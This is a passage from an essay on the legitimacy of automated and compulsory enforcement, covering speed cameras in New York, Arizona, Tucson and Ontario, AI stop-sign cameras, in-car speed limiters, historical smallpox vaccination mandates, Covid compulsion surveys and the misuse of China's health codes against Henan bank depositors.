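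Some separation of cars and pedestrians was probably unavoidable once there were millions of cars. But the campaign also determined who had to wait for whom, and pedestrians had no comparably strong organisation. People came to regard jaywalking as foolish partly because an industry that stood to gain a great deal had worked to make it look that way. Their acceptance of the rule is therefore weak evidence that it divided the street fairly.

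Drivers had to accept limits too. Missouri and Massachusetts began requiring licences in 1903, and by the mid-1950s every state did. A licence comes closer to individual consent than most restrictions do, because the driver applies for it and usually has to learn the rules first. But someone who needs a car to get to work has little choice. Traffic signals make mutual compliance visible, because a driver waiting at a red light can see that the cross traffic is moving and that other drivers are waiting too.

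Seat-belt laws were harder to justify, since someone who doesn't wear a belt mostly endangers himself. Massachusetts voters repealed their state's law in 1986, less than a year after it took effect. The legislature passed another in 1994, and voters kept it. National belt use rose from about 14 percent in 1983 to about 90 percent in recent years.

Before 1967, British police relied on an officer's opinion to show that a driver was unfit to drive. The drink-driving law of that year set a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood and introduced roadside breath tests, so that an instrument supplied the evidence. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by about two-thirds at first. The effect then faded, apparently because drivers learned how rarely the police tested anyone. The limit itself became widely accepted, so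 people do not object to machine evidence as such.

### What cameras do to crashes

Speed cameras avoid the problem that weakened Britain's breath tests, which was that checks were rare. Their effect is hard to measure, because cities tend to put cameras where there have been many recent crashes. A junction that averages five crashes a year but by chance had eight last year will probably have fewer next year, with or without a camera.

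Because New York City installed its speed cameras gradually between 2014 and 2023, *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) could compare the change in crashes where a camera had been installed with the change over the same months in places that did not yet have one. Across records of 700,000 collisions, it found that cameras reduced collisions by 5 percent a month on average, and by 30 percent over the seven months after installation. The two figures agree if the monthly reductions compound (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70), in which case 30 percent is the reduction reached by the seventh month, not the average over all seven.

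Other studies have used different comparisons. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Urban Speed Cameras on Traffic Safety* (Guerra, 2024) compared Roosevelt Boulevard, a notoriously dangerous 12-lane road in Philadelphia, with the five most similar roads in the city. *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* (Graham, Naik and colleagues, 2019) combined a model of which English sites receive cameras with a model of how many collisions each site would have had without one. The resulting estimate is sound if either model is right. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* describes a separate analysis of New York's cameras, and *25 years of providing evidence on road safety interventions* reviews evaluations from Barcelona.

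| Source | Place | Change with cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Stagoff-Belfort and colleagues | New York, 2014–2023 | Collisions down 30%, injuries down 16% |
| NYU Tandon | New York, 2019–2021 | Crashes down 14% |
| Guerra | Philadelphia, 2018–2022 | Crashes down 33%, against a rise of 0.4% on similar roads |
| Graham and colleagues | England | Collisions down 15% |
| *25 years of providing evidence* | Barcelona | Injury collisions down 27% after two years, but no effect on arterial roads |

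These results make it likely that cameras prevent crashes nearby, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The two New York estimates differ by a factor of two, and cameras had a large effect on Philadelphia's arterial road but none on Barcelona's. The evidence on deaths is more limited because deaths are rare. On Roosevelt Boulevard they fell only from 1.10 to 1.06 a month, while on the similar roads they doubled. To conclude that cameras saved lives there, we have to assume that deaths on the boulevard would also have risen sharply without them, during a pandemic that changed how people drove.

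### Arizona and Tucson

On 3 November 2026, about 61 percent of Arizona voters approved Proposition 319 to restrict traffic cameras, according to ABC15's *Arizona voters will decide the future of photo enforcement cameras*. Under the terms in the Arizona Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution 1004* (2026), a town or state agency may use speed or red-light cameras only if it has signed a contract to operate them by the end of 2026. Towns with a contract must win a local vote at the next general election and again every ten years, and those that lose have 90 days to stop using the cameras. Axios' *Capitol Roundup* (2026) reported that legislators who opposed cameras put the measure to voters to get round the governor's veto.

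Under Arizona's Prop 319, a town without a camera contract by the deadline cannot ask its residents to approve cameras later, as ABC15's *Prop 319 could give Arizona voters a say on traffic cameras* explained before the election. But the measure's sponsor, state senator Wendy Rogers, told voters in *Vote YES on Prop 319 to BAN Photo Radar* that a city wanting new cameras would need their approval first. Some people may have voted yes to gain a local choice that the measure took away. The authorisation is still valid, but a referendum doesn't guarantee that voters know what they are authorising.

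Tucson's voters banned the city's traffic cameras in 2015. In the summer of 2026 the city council began looking for a new supplier, hoping to sign a contract before the deadline and let residents decide again. Proposition 319 then passed in Tucson by almost 15 points, and a few weeks later the council dropped the plan by six votes to one. Mayor Regina Romero told the Arizona Daily Star that she was "flabbergasted" by the public vote, given the city's traffic deaths, but was unwilling to go against it. Miranda Schubert, who cast the dissenting vote, replied that signing a contract would have kept open the residents' chance to reconsider. She seems to have had the better argument, because Tucson cannot now bring cameras back unless the state's voters change the law.

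The safety figures in this debate were weaker evidence than those from New York. The Star reports that Tucson's traffic deaths rose by 80 percent in the decade after the cameras were removed. According to a city memo quoted in KGUN's *Red light cameras, photo radar could return to Tucson intersections*, deaths were 111 percent higher in 2022–2024 than in 2013–2015. But traffic deaths across the United States also rose by about a fifth between 2015 and 2022, and KGUN's *Tucson Council won’t bring back red light cameras* mentions cameras at only eight intersections. Removing them may have led to some deaths, but it is very unlikely to have doubled the number across the whole city.

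Residents complained about money, errors and surveillance. Some believed the city had drawn the boundaries of intersections to issue more tickets. Others thought the safety figures looked good only because drivers avoided the intersections with cameras. Schubert blamed the result partly on confusion with number-plate readers, which record every passing car, whereas a speed camera photographs only those that trigger it. KNAU's *Arizona voters approved most GOP-backed ballot measures* (2026) points out that Proposition 319 does not affect plate readers, so if voters wanted less surveillance, they removed the less intrusive device.

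### Ontario's ban

Ontario's legislature banned municipal speed cameras in October 2025 without a referendum. The ban passed by 69 votes to 41, ten days after the government introduced it and with limited debate and public consultation, according to CP24's *Ford government passes bill banning municipal speed cameras in Ontario* (2025). More than 40 municipalities had installed over 700 cameras. Premier Doug Ford called them a "cash grab". According to the Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures*, a ticket that arrives weeks later does not stop anyone from speeding at the time.

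One camera, on Toronto's Parkside Drive, had issued more than 70,000 tickets worth over $7.5 million. CityNews' *‘Predictable’: Data shows speeding on Parkside Dr. up over 200 per cent* (2026) reports that vandals cut it down seven times in ten months and once dumped it in a pond. Ford took the number of tickets as proof that the camera wasn't slowing people down. But after the ban, a local campaign group counted more than three times as many vehicles doing at least 60 km/h in Parkside's 40 km/h zone. The camera had evidently deterred many drivers, even though thousands of others still sped.

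Ottawa's figures show how quickly compliance can disappear. Global News' *‘A clear setback’: More drivers speeding in Ottawa with photo radar gone* gives the share of drivers who kept to the limit at six of the city's first camera sites:

| | Drivers within the limit |
|---|---|
| Before the cameras | 16% |
| After four years with cameras | 87% |
| One week after removal | 62% |
| Twelve weeks after removal | 41% |

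The drop in the first week probably came from drivers who had slowed down only to avoid a fine. Levi's account would predict the slower decline afterwards, as willing drivers see others speeding and stop complying. Some people may also have taken longer to hear that the cameras had gone. About two-thirds of the improvement made over four years disappeared within twelve weeks.

In Toronto, the share of vehicles going at least 11 km/h over the limit rose from 2 to 8.1 percent after the province banned speed cameras, according to Global News' *Speeding increases in Toronto significantly after province turns off cameras*. The city had 25 fatal collisions in the six months after the ban, but only two were within 100 metres of a former camera site, so the effect on deaths is unclear.

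*Most Toronto, GTA residents want more speed cameras* (CityNews, 2026) reports that 68 percent of Torontonians polled a year after the ban wanted more cameras. The pollster said that perhaps almost half agreed with Ford that the cameras were a cash grab. Some residents must hold both opinions, and they may distrust the city's motives but still want cars to slow down outside their children's school. Support was highest, at 75 percent, among households earning $50,000 or less, although a fixed fine hurts them most.

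### AI cameras at Virginia's stop signs

A speed camera needs only radar and a speed threshold, but judging whether a car has come to a full stop, or whether a pedestrian had already stepped into the road, used to require a person. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2026 lets local governments use AI cameras to make these judgments.

Errors are a greater concern here. Suppose 2,000 cars pass a stop sign in a day and 100 of them fail to stop. The camera detects all 100, but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 1,900 that stopped. So 19 of the 119 flagged drivers, or about one in six, are innocent, even though the camera classifies about 99 percent of all cars correctly.

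Police review could catch most of these mistakes. Obvio, the company that makes the cameras, says that an officer must approve each citation and that footage stays on the device unless the system detects a violation. But BGR's *Virginia's New AI Traffic Cameras Are Already Frustrating Local Residents* describes a driver who received several tickets and had to write a statement to the company, which then removed three of them. Her case suggests that a private firm was in practice deciding whether to withdraw an accusation made under public law, though it doesn't show how common errors are.

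The reviewer also needs enough time to review each citation. The Arizona Senate (2026) amended a bill so that a mayor would have to sign every camera citation. Tucson's old programme issued about 46,000 citations a year, so its mayor would have had to sign about 126 a day, including weekends. With that workload, a mayor could either sign citations without reviewing them or let most offenders go.

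### Why perfect enforcement can cost a rule its support

Drivers who accept a 40 mph limit may have in mind the limit as the police have always enforced it. KJZZ's *Voters pass Prop. 319, banning photo traffic enforcement in Arizona, AP says* (2026) reports that supporters of the proposition argued that officers often let drivers off for going slightly too fast, while a camera tickets everyone above a set speed. A driver can also explain to an officer that they are taking someone to hospital.

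Many speed cameras are set to allow some margin over the limit. Philadelphia's ticket only drivers going at least 11 mph over. But once drivers know the margin, they can treat it as the real limit, and whoever set it has in effect rewritten the law. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers automated speeding tickets under the same law, using data from a real car journey. Those told to follow the letter of the law wrote programs that issued hundreds of tickets for the trip, while those told to follow its intent wrote programs that issued very few.

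Officials may also have set the limit with leniency in mind. If they want traffic to move at 40 mph and know that most people drive 5 mph over the posted limit, they will post 35. A camera that enforces 35 exactly then slows traffic more than they intended.

Fines have the same problem. Legislators who expect the police to catch few offenders may set a high fine to make up for it. If officers catch one speeding trip in 200 and the fine is $300, a habitual speeder can expect to pay

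$300 / 200 = $1.50 per trip.

A camera that catches every trip raises the effective penalty to $300 per trip, although nobody has voted for a harsher one. Delayed notices make this worse. If the first notice takes 15 working days to arrive, someone who speeds past a new camera twice a day will already have 30 tickets, which total $1,500 even at New York's $50 each. Philadelphia dealt with this by sending only warnings for the first two months, which is broadly consistent with Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions.

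The money also gives people a reason to doubt the authority's motives. Rogers complained that Arizona cities split the proceeds of each ticket with out-of-state companies. A vendor that earns a share of every fine loses income when drivers obey the law, just as the companies in the Medicare trial lose income when they approve treatment. The suspicion is sometimes justified. In Chicago, a city official was sentenced in 2016 to ten years in prison for taking bribes from the camera company Redflex.

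A government can face the same conflict without a vendor when it relies on fines to fund public programs, even worthwhile ones. Ottawa's cameras brought in about $15 million a year for road safety projects, and after the ban the city halved its planned spending on those projects from $15 million to $7.5 million.

In Levi's terms, cameras can reassure drivers that others are complying while giving them new reasons to distrust the authority. Revenue causes most of this distrust and is the easiest cause to address. A city can pay its vendor a fixed fee, so the company gains nothing from extra tickets. The city can also publish what it collects and return the money to residents. In June 2026 the Tucson councilman Paul Cunningham thought voters would accept cameras if the city resolved its concerns about accuracy and the vendor's share, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Why red-light cameras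 could return to Tucson*. He warned that the programme would end again as soon as people had a reason to distrust it.

### Replies in favour of cameras

Police discretion appeals less to people who rarely benefit from it, because an officer who can let one driver off can also choose whom to stop. Rutgers University's *STUDY* (2025), a summary of the New York research, notes that traffic stops are the most common contact between police and the public in the United States, and that officers use minor violations as a pretext for stops that have little to do with safety and occasionally end in a death. A camera can record a violation without an officer stopping the driver or searching the car.

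Cameras that detect every driver's violations equally can still affect some groups more than others. In 2022 ProPublica found that households in Chicago's majority Black and Hispanic ZIP codes had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas, partly because of where the wide, fast roads were. A city can reduce this gap by rebuilding those roads or moving the cameras, but people have to check the results for each area rather than rely on the machine being impartial.

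Near-certain detection also lets a city lower its fines. New York's cameras carry a flat $50 fine and no points on the licence, while a police ticket can carry a fine of hundreds of dollars and three or more points. In Vital City, the New York researchers report that each camera issues many tickets in its first month and far fewer after that, whereas a city interested only in revenue would want the number to stay high. They also suggest scaling fines to income, since $50 is a much heavier burden for a poor driver than for a rich one.

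These replies answer most of the objections about severity and some about fairness, but not the objection that a limit is tolerable only because drivers can break it when they need to. The better remedy for that objection may be to raise the limit, because a limit that nobody would vote for if it were always enforced is probably too low. Cameras would at least force officials to discuss the change.

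### Limits inside the vehicle

A device in the car can prevent speeding. Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the European Union have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which reads road signs or a digital map and reacts when the car exceeds the limit. Depending on the model, it sounds a warning, vibrates or pushes back against the driver's foot, or reduces engine power. The rule restricts manufacturers much more than drivers, who can override the system by pressing harder on the accelerator or switch it off, though it comes back on the next time they start the car.

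New York's legislature passed a stricter measure, the "Stop Super Speeder" bill, in 2026, according to Streetsblog NYC. The New York researchers say it requires drivers with many camera violations to install a limiter that keeps the car within 5 mph of the legal limit. Some drivers had collected hundreds of $50 tickets without changing how they drove. The city had earlier tried to make repeat offenders take a safety course or lose their cars, but it enrolled only 1,605 drivers and impounded just 1.7 percent of the cars belonging to those who ignored the order.

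Americans have rejected devices that restrict what a car can do before. Cincinnati's voters rejected speed governors in 1923. Federal rules later led manufacturers to build 1974 models that would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. So many drivers complained that Congress ended the requirement in October 1974. Ten years later, states began fining people for not wearing a belt, and most of those laws have lasted. Both the fines and the device were meant to make people wear seat belts, so drivers seem to have objected specifically to being prevented from driving, although early belts were also uncomfortable and the devices often malfunctioned.

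Ontario's government took the other side. Its transport minister defended the camera ban by saying that drivers cannot speed over a speed bump, and Ford wanted roads that physically slow people down. They thought it unfair to punish speeding but were willing to make it nearly impossible. Speed bumps have some advantages over a limiter, because they are visible to everyone, treat every car alike and collect no data. A limiter applies wherever the driver goes, and a manufacturer or government could change its settings overnight. But speed bumps also slow fire engines and ambulances, which is why Toronto's mayor wants cameras back on main roads.

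There are good reasons to demand more before a government makes an offence impossible. A fine leaves people free to break the rule and accept the consequences, as a parent with a badly injured child might. They can then defend themselves in court, and a judge may decide that the rule is wrong or doesn't apply. If the car prevents the offence, there is usually no hearing. Legislators also learn less, because a perfect block leaves no record of how many people would have broken the law. When thousands of people do break a law, somebody may ask whether it is sensible.

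On the other hand, a fine does not help a pedestrian who has already been hit. Preventing speeding also spares the driver a penalty, and a low-income driver may well prefer a speed limiter to another ticket. Nobody has a general right to drive at 60 in a school zone, so a driver who can no longer do so has lost very little.

Neither method can get unanimous consent. But the argument for stronger authorisation is convincing when a block applies to everyone and has no override, because people then cannot break the rule even with good reason. The argument is much weaker for New York's repeat speeders, who have had many notices and chances to contest them, and lose only a freedom they have repeatedly abused. A legislature could reasonably require limiters for them by ordinary law while leaving other drivers an override.

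Similarly, the controller for the hundred households could let a household press a button, draw its full 4 kW for the evening, and pay a small charge, instead of switching off its oven at the first excess kilowatt. The line can handle ten households doing this at once. The controller would have to refuse the eleventh, and residents should know this before they vote on the scheme.

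## Emergency limits and exemptions: public health mandates

Public health mandates have usually come with a stated danger, limits on the government's power, and some way out for people who cannot or will not comply. In 1902, an adult in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who refused compulsory smallpox vaccination had to pay $5, perhaps three days' wages for a labourer. A household that can pay a small charge to draw its full 4 kW has a similar lawful way out of its limit.

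### The legal test in *Jacobson*

The leading American case on these mandates is the US Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). The state law, as the Court quoted it, required a town's board of health to mandate vaccination "if, in its opinion, it is necessary for the public health or safety". In February 1902 the Cambridge board stated that smallpox was increasing and ordered everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated in the past five years to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, saying that vaccination had made him very ill as a child. The city prosecuted him, and the Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two.

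The Court limited this power. According to Academy4SC's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, the threat to health must be real, and the measure must prevent or end it rather than be arbitrary. The measure also must not do a person more harm than good or endanger their health. The law excused children whom a doctor had certified as unfit for vaccination but didn't mention adults. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that courts could still protect an adult in the same condition. Jacobson did not qualify because a childhood illness didn't show that vaccination would harm him as an adult.

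This test gives officials a lot of discretion. The board decided whether there was a danger, and judges would step in only if it acted unreasonably. The Court later applied the precedent where there was no epidemic. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), it cited *Jacobson* when it let Virginia sterilise a woman whom officials called feeble-minded. Unlike Jacobson, she did not have the option of paying a $5 fine instead of undergoing the procedure.

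### Smallpox vaccination in England

England made infant vaccination compulsory in 1853, and in 1867 Parliament provided for stricter enforcement, with prosecutions and fines for parents. Newsom Kerr (2025), in *An ‘arsenal for the supply of ammunition for the defence of vaccination’*, reports that fewer than 5 percent of infants in England and Wales missed vaccination in 1873, but as resistance grew, the share rose to about a third by the end of the century. Many doctors thought it beneath them to answer the objections and relied on the law to deal with anyone who refused.

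Prosecuting parents who refused to vaccinate their children won them sympathy. In Leicester in 1885, at least 80,000 people attended a protest where demonstrators hanged Edward Jenner, the pioneer of the vaccine, in effigy. A newspaper account in *Anti-vaccination movements in the world and in Brazil* describes a crowd cheering a young mother and two men as they went into the police cells, because they had chosen prison over vaccinating their children.

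Locally elected boards of guardians enforced the vaccination law, so voters could stop enforcement without changing the law. Leicester's guardians refused even to appoint a vaccination officer. According to *The Leicester Guardians*, an 1899 editorial in the medical journal The Hospital, the High Court ordered them to make the appointment, and a crowd of reportedly 10,000 welcomed them home.

Glover's *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester* (1894) reports that the town responded to smallpox by isolating patients and revaccinating the nurses, the inspectors and everyone else in the patient's house. Leicester still relied on the vaccine, but it put strong pressure on a few households rather than on every parent. An AI coordinator with good data could likewise restrict fewer people, but each of them more heavily. The method did not keep smallpox out. *Small-Pox* (1905) reports 262 cases in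 Leicester in a year, against 455 in London, which had about twenty times as many people.

Gloucester's board of guardians stopped prosecuting parents for not vaccinating their children in 1887, and within a decade nearly 85 percent of the city's children were unvaccinated. An epidemic in 1896 killed 434 people. The board resumed enforcement, and a committee went door to door and carried out nearly 35,000 vaccinations in two months, in a city of 42,000. But leading opponents of vaccination won every contested seat on the city council and the board at the next election, and enforcement soon ended again. The epidemic had persuaded people to get vaccinated but not to accept a permanent mandate.

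### What the conscience clause did

In 1898 Parliament let parents claim an exemption if they could satisfy a magistrate that they conscientiously believed vaccination would harm their child. Magistrates applied this test in different ways. *Annotations* (1902), in The Hospital, describes a rule that parents must show grounds specific to their own child, and complains that the rule confused "conscientious" with "reasonable". It concedes that a literal reading might make the duty too easy to evade. In 1907 Parliament let parents make a sworn declaration instead of satisfying a magistrate. *The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907) puts the cost of a declaration at between a shilling and one shilling and sixpence.

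Vaccination coverage had begun falling long before the exemption that critics blamed for it. According to the minister's figures in *The Government and Vaccination*, an 1899 editorial, the number of children left unvaccinated each year rose from 136,000 in 1885 to 370,000 in 1898, for a total of about 3.2 million. By January 1899 parents had obtained 239,000 exemption certificates. The editorial concluded that the new law had legalised about one-seventh of the neglect, but its own figures give about one-fourteenth. At first, then, the clause mostly made refusal legal for people who were already refusing.

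The later effect of the easier exemption is less clear. In Gloucester, 45 percent of infants went unvaccinated in 1909, 60 percent in 1912, and over 80 percent throughout the 1920s. The exemption may have contributed, but the city had also stopped enforcing the law. A Cynical Observer (1913) argued in *The British Attitude Towards Vaccination Laws* that more and more people will take a comfortable way out of a law once somebody points it out. England ended compulsory vaccination in 1948.

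The clause brought the mandate somewhat closer to real consent, because a parent who could have refused but complied had made a choice. A parent who couldn't convince a magistrate still had no choice, and the people an unvaccinated child might infect had no say.

Exemptions are therefore scarce, as they are on the power line. Measles outbreaks are hard to prevent unless about 95 percent of people are vaccinated, so only about 5 percent can be exempt. Some of those exemptions have to go to people who cannot safely have the vaccine.

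Some American states have removed exemptions from school vaccine mandates. In *Strict school vaccine mandates work, and parents don’t game the system*, Yang, Bald and Gold summarise their study of about 2.8 million children starting school between 2011 and 2023. In the four states that ended all non-medical exemptions, exemption rates fell by 3.2 percentage points within three years, while medical exemptions rose by only 0.4 points. Many parents had apparently used the exemption because it was available. Others may have objected sincerely but given in because their child needed a school. The figures cover only children in school, so they could miss families who switched to homeschooling.

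### Willingness under compulsion

Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, surveyed 4,799 people in Germany in spring 2020 to measure how compulsion affects people's willingness to follow Covid-19 measures. She asked how far they agreed with following five measures themselves, first if the government strongly recommended each measure and then if it made the measure compulsory and checked compliance.

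The difference was largest for a contact-tracing app, which 36 percent fully agreed to use if it was voluntary but only 18 percent if it was compulsory. The share who did not agree at all rose from 22 to 41 percent. People were also less willing to limit contacts or get vaccinated under compulsion, but their willingness to wear masks or accept travel limits did not differ significantly on average. When Germany launched a voluntary app, downloads in the first six weeks equalled about 37 percent of suitable phones, close to the survey's 36 percent.

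These results only partly fit the idea of contingent consent, that willing people should welcome enforcement because it stops others from cheating. Depending on the measure, 12 to 28 percent were more willing under compulsion, but 25 to 40 percent were less willing. People who distrusted the government reacted worse to compulsion, and so did those who thought most people could be trusted, perhaps because they saw no need for it.

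*Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2021) suggests several reasons why people may resist a vaccine mandate. People dislike losing control over a decision. A mandate can also make vaccination feel less like a moral choice, so that people who would have done it for others no longer see it that way. And a government that compels people may give the impression that it distrusts them, or that nobody would choose the vaccine.

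They interviewed 2,653 of the same people again in the autumn of 2020. The share who fully agreed to compulsory vaccination had fallen from 44 to 28 percent, even though daily infections were about 15 times higher. Agreement to voluntary vaccination had hardly changed.

Compulsion may also weaken the example that vaccinated people set, because nobody can tell whether they wanted the vaccine. Schmelz and Bowles built a model of this, and a simple version with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose 30 of 100 people want the vaccine whatever others do, and every ten vaccinated people persuade another six. The number vaccinated voluntarily then settles at *f*, where

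*f* = 30 + 0.6*f*, so *f* = 75.

If the town needs 70 people vaccinated, it doesn't need a mandate. Suppose a mandate reduces the number who want the vaccine at the start from 30 to 25, and the number who come to want it for every ten people vaccinated from six to five. When 70 people have been vaccinated, only 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 want to be, so the town has forced ten people unnecessarily. But if only 20 people had wanted the vaccine at the start, voluntary vaccination would have stopped at 50, and the town would have needed the mandate despite its drawbacks.

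The timing of a mandate can also affect how much opposition it creates. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, surveyed 2,018 people three times. Only 3.3 percent opposed voluntary vaccination every time, but 16.5 percent opposed a mandate every time. Three-quarters of those consistent opponents of a mandate had been willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey, so an early mandate could have turned passing doubts into lasting opposition. By late July 2021, when 73 percent of adults had received a first dose, a mandate would have had little net effect on the attitudes of the rest.

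*An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) reports a survey of 3,306 Germans in April 2022. In the survey, 43 percent fully agreed to keep their living room at or below 21°C if this was voluntary, but only 15 percent did if the government enforced it. Telling people that free riders would be punished made almost no difference. People who believed the heating limit would be effective did not mind compulsion any less. By contrast, people who strongly believed in masks or travel limits during Covid were more willing to comply when the measure was compulsory.

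All these surveys measured how people felt about complying, not whether they would comply. Germany also faced an energy crisis soon after the last survey, and people might accept a heating limit more readily if they thought the gas could run out. Even so, the households on the power line could agree that everyone should use less and still resent a controller that forces them to.

### Certificates and uptake

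Several European governments used a milder form of compulsion, requiring people to show a Covid certificate to enter places such as restaurants. At first, people could get a certificate through vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test, so those who objected to the vaccine could keep taking tests. Some governments later stopped accepting tests at many venues.

*The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* estimated how many people would have had a first dose by the end of 2021 without certificates:

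| | When certificates were announced | End of 2021 | Estimate without certificates | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 53.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% | 13.0 points (9.7–14.9) |
| Italy | 61.6% | 80.1% | 70.4% | 9.7 points (5.4–12.3) |
| Germany | 62.5% | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 points (2.6–6.9) |

The fourth column is a model's estimate, since nobody can observe what would have happened in France without certificates. Other research is mostly consistent with it. *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake* found that 12 of 16 studies linked certificates to more vaccination or greater willingness to be vaccinated. One of those studies found no effect among people who did not want a certificate.

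Outright mandates had less consistent results. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* reports that daily doses rose temporarily after Italy's mandate but fell after Austria's. Pharmacy Times' *US Vaccine Mandates During COVID-19 Did Not Raise Vaccination Rates* reports that mandates in American cities had little effect, possibly because people could easily avoid them.

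### Higher compliance and lower trust

Compulsion can raise compliance and lower trust at the same time. By the French estimate, 13 of every 100 people had a first dose because of the certificate. Health officials count those doses the same way whether or not people resented the requirement. The effect of any resentment may appear only later, when the government recommends another vaccine without requiring it.

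There are signs of this in Western Australia. *Using Aboriginal participatory action research within a mixed methods study* surveyed Aboriginal women there about a workplace mandate. Forty-eight percent said the mandate had strongly influenced their decision to get vaccinated, and 52 percent intended to have no more doses than it required. The survey had only about 108 participants and cannot show what they would have done without the mandate. Gavi's *We can’t entirely blame COVID vaccine mandates for lower vaccination rates today*, by a researcher who is evaluating such mandates, describes people who had routinely vaccinated before the pandemic and vowed never to vaccinate again. She notes that lockdowns and border closures happened at the same time, and that trust has also fallen in countries that largely avoided mandates.

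Opposition may also spread to older mandates. CIDRAP's *Pandemic changed attitudes toward mandating childhood vaccinations* reports that support for school vaccine requirements fell in American polls from 2015 to 2023. More people opposed mandates in general, though they had not become more worried about the safety of routine vaccines.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Does experience of vaccination improve vaccine confidence* followed 9,229 Americans until July 2023 and found that people became less mistrustful of vaccines after a Covid vaccination. Support for Stockholm's congestion charge similarly grew with experience. But many of these Americans had chosen the vaccine freely, so the finding may not apply to people who felt forced. *Impact of vaccine mandates and removals on COVID-19 vaccine uptake in Australia*, a plan for a larger study, says little is known about how ending mandates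 affected uptake of later doses.

Some ethicists would accept a loss of trust. *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity* argues that if misinformation leaves too few children protected, a democracy does better to make vaccination compulsory than to suppress false opinions. That seems right when the danger to children is serious and persuasion has failed. But if a government compels people before trying to persuade them, they may be less willing to believe it in the next emergency.

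### China's health codes

China used software to decide who could move around during the pandemic. Local governments ran their own versions of a "health code", a coloured code on a person's phone. Hangzhou launched an early version in February 2020. People entered their identity number, symptoms and recent travel, and the software combined these with official records. Later versions used test results and the places where people had scanned a code at the door. Someone with a green code could move about normally, while yellow or red meant restrictions. Users often couldn't tell why their colour had changed.

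Sixth Tone explains that red was only for infected people and their suspected close contacts, and that the colour determined access to public places and services. A guard at a station or shopping centre only had to check the colour.

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Some customers travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest, and in June their health codes turned red. Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* gives the official count of 1,317 depositors with red codes. Of these, 446 got them after scanning a venue's code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside the city and had scanned a Zhengzhou venue's code that somebody sent them. Officials must have been able to identify bank customers among the health code system's users.

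*Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reported the depositors' complaints on 15 June. Zhengzhou announced an investigation two days later and said on 22 June that it had punished five people. According to the official statement in Asia Financial, two officials at the city's epidemic control headquarters had "decided without authorisation" to stop the depositors from travelling, and three others had carried out their orders. Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China’s Health Code System* (2022) reports that one of the three was an executive of a local data company. In July, depositors' codes turned red again, and Yicai Global could not explain why in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*.

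People, not the software, decided to block the protest, but the system made it easy because it could already stop anyone in the city and nobody at the door could see the reason. Henan's rules against misusing the codes did not prevent the misuse. The punishments came after depositors had made it public, and the depositors noticed it because the codes of so many customers of the same few banks turned red at once.

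Misuse would be harder to notice on the power line. If the controller gave critics of the residents' association 2.4 kW instead of 3, they might blame the weather, since their limits change every evening. An independent inspector could check whether households that complain receive lower limits, but only if the controller records a reason for each limit and nobody in the association can edit the record. Preventing the controller from linking its data to other records, such as who signed a petition, would be safer still.

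Automation could make this kind of abuse either easier or harder. In Zhengzhou the two officials needed three other people to carry out the plan, and any of them could have refused. An AI coordinator might do the work without them. But designers could build a system that issues a red code only after a positive test or a recorded contact. This would protect people only if the officials who want the red codes cannot change the system's instructions.

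### Exemptions from a machine

An AI coordinator could probably handle many medical exemptions better than a busy office. It could answer within minutes and apply the same standard to everyone, which England's magistrates did not. Consistency can also reduce abuse. In California, medical exemptions rose after the state ended non-medical ones, then fell after the state began reviewing them centrally in 2021.

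Exemptions are hardest to decide in cases lawmakers did not foresee, such as an adult who is medically unfit for vaccination under a law that excuses only children. Justice Harlan could allow for that adult in Jacobson v. Massachusetts because he considered the law's purpose. An AI system that only checks a list of exemptions would refuse, while one that can reason about the law's purpose might grant exemptions its designers never intended. A legislature could let the system approve exemptions but require a person to decide any refusal. Mistaken approvals would then use up some of the limited number of exemptions, but the system could not force a dangerous treatment on anyone on its own.

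Telling objectors from free riders is harder, because both claim to object. A system that tried to judge sincerity from people's messages and purchases would invade their privacy and teach them to act in ways that look sincere. It would also repeat the magistrates' mistake of treating unusual beliefs as insincere.

A better approach is to offer an exemption that appeals only to people with a real objection. If a household says it objects to having a machine watch its electricity use, for example, the association could offer it a simple fuse with a fixed limit of 2.8 kW and no monitoring. The controller's limits average 3 kW, so a free rider who wants more power would turn the fuse down, while a household that cares about privacy might accept it. The association doesn't have to judge whether an objection is sincere, and the line stays safe as long as its capacity doesn't fall too far.

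This works less well when the alternative costs money, as the $5 penalty in Massachusetts did, because a rich free rider can afford it and a poor objector can't. It also doesn't help a household that objects to any limit, because a free rider would make the same demand. The German surveys suggest that such firm objectors may be few, at least for voluntary vaccination. If the line has room for them, the association could exempt them.

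### Who says the emergency is over

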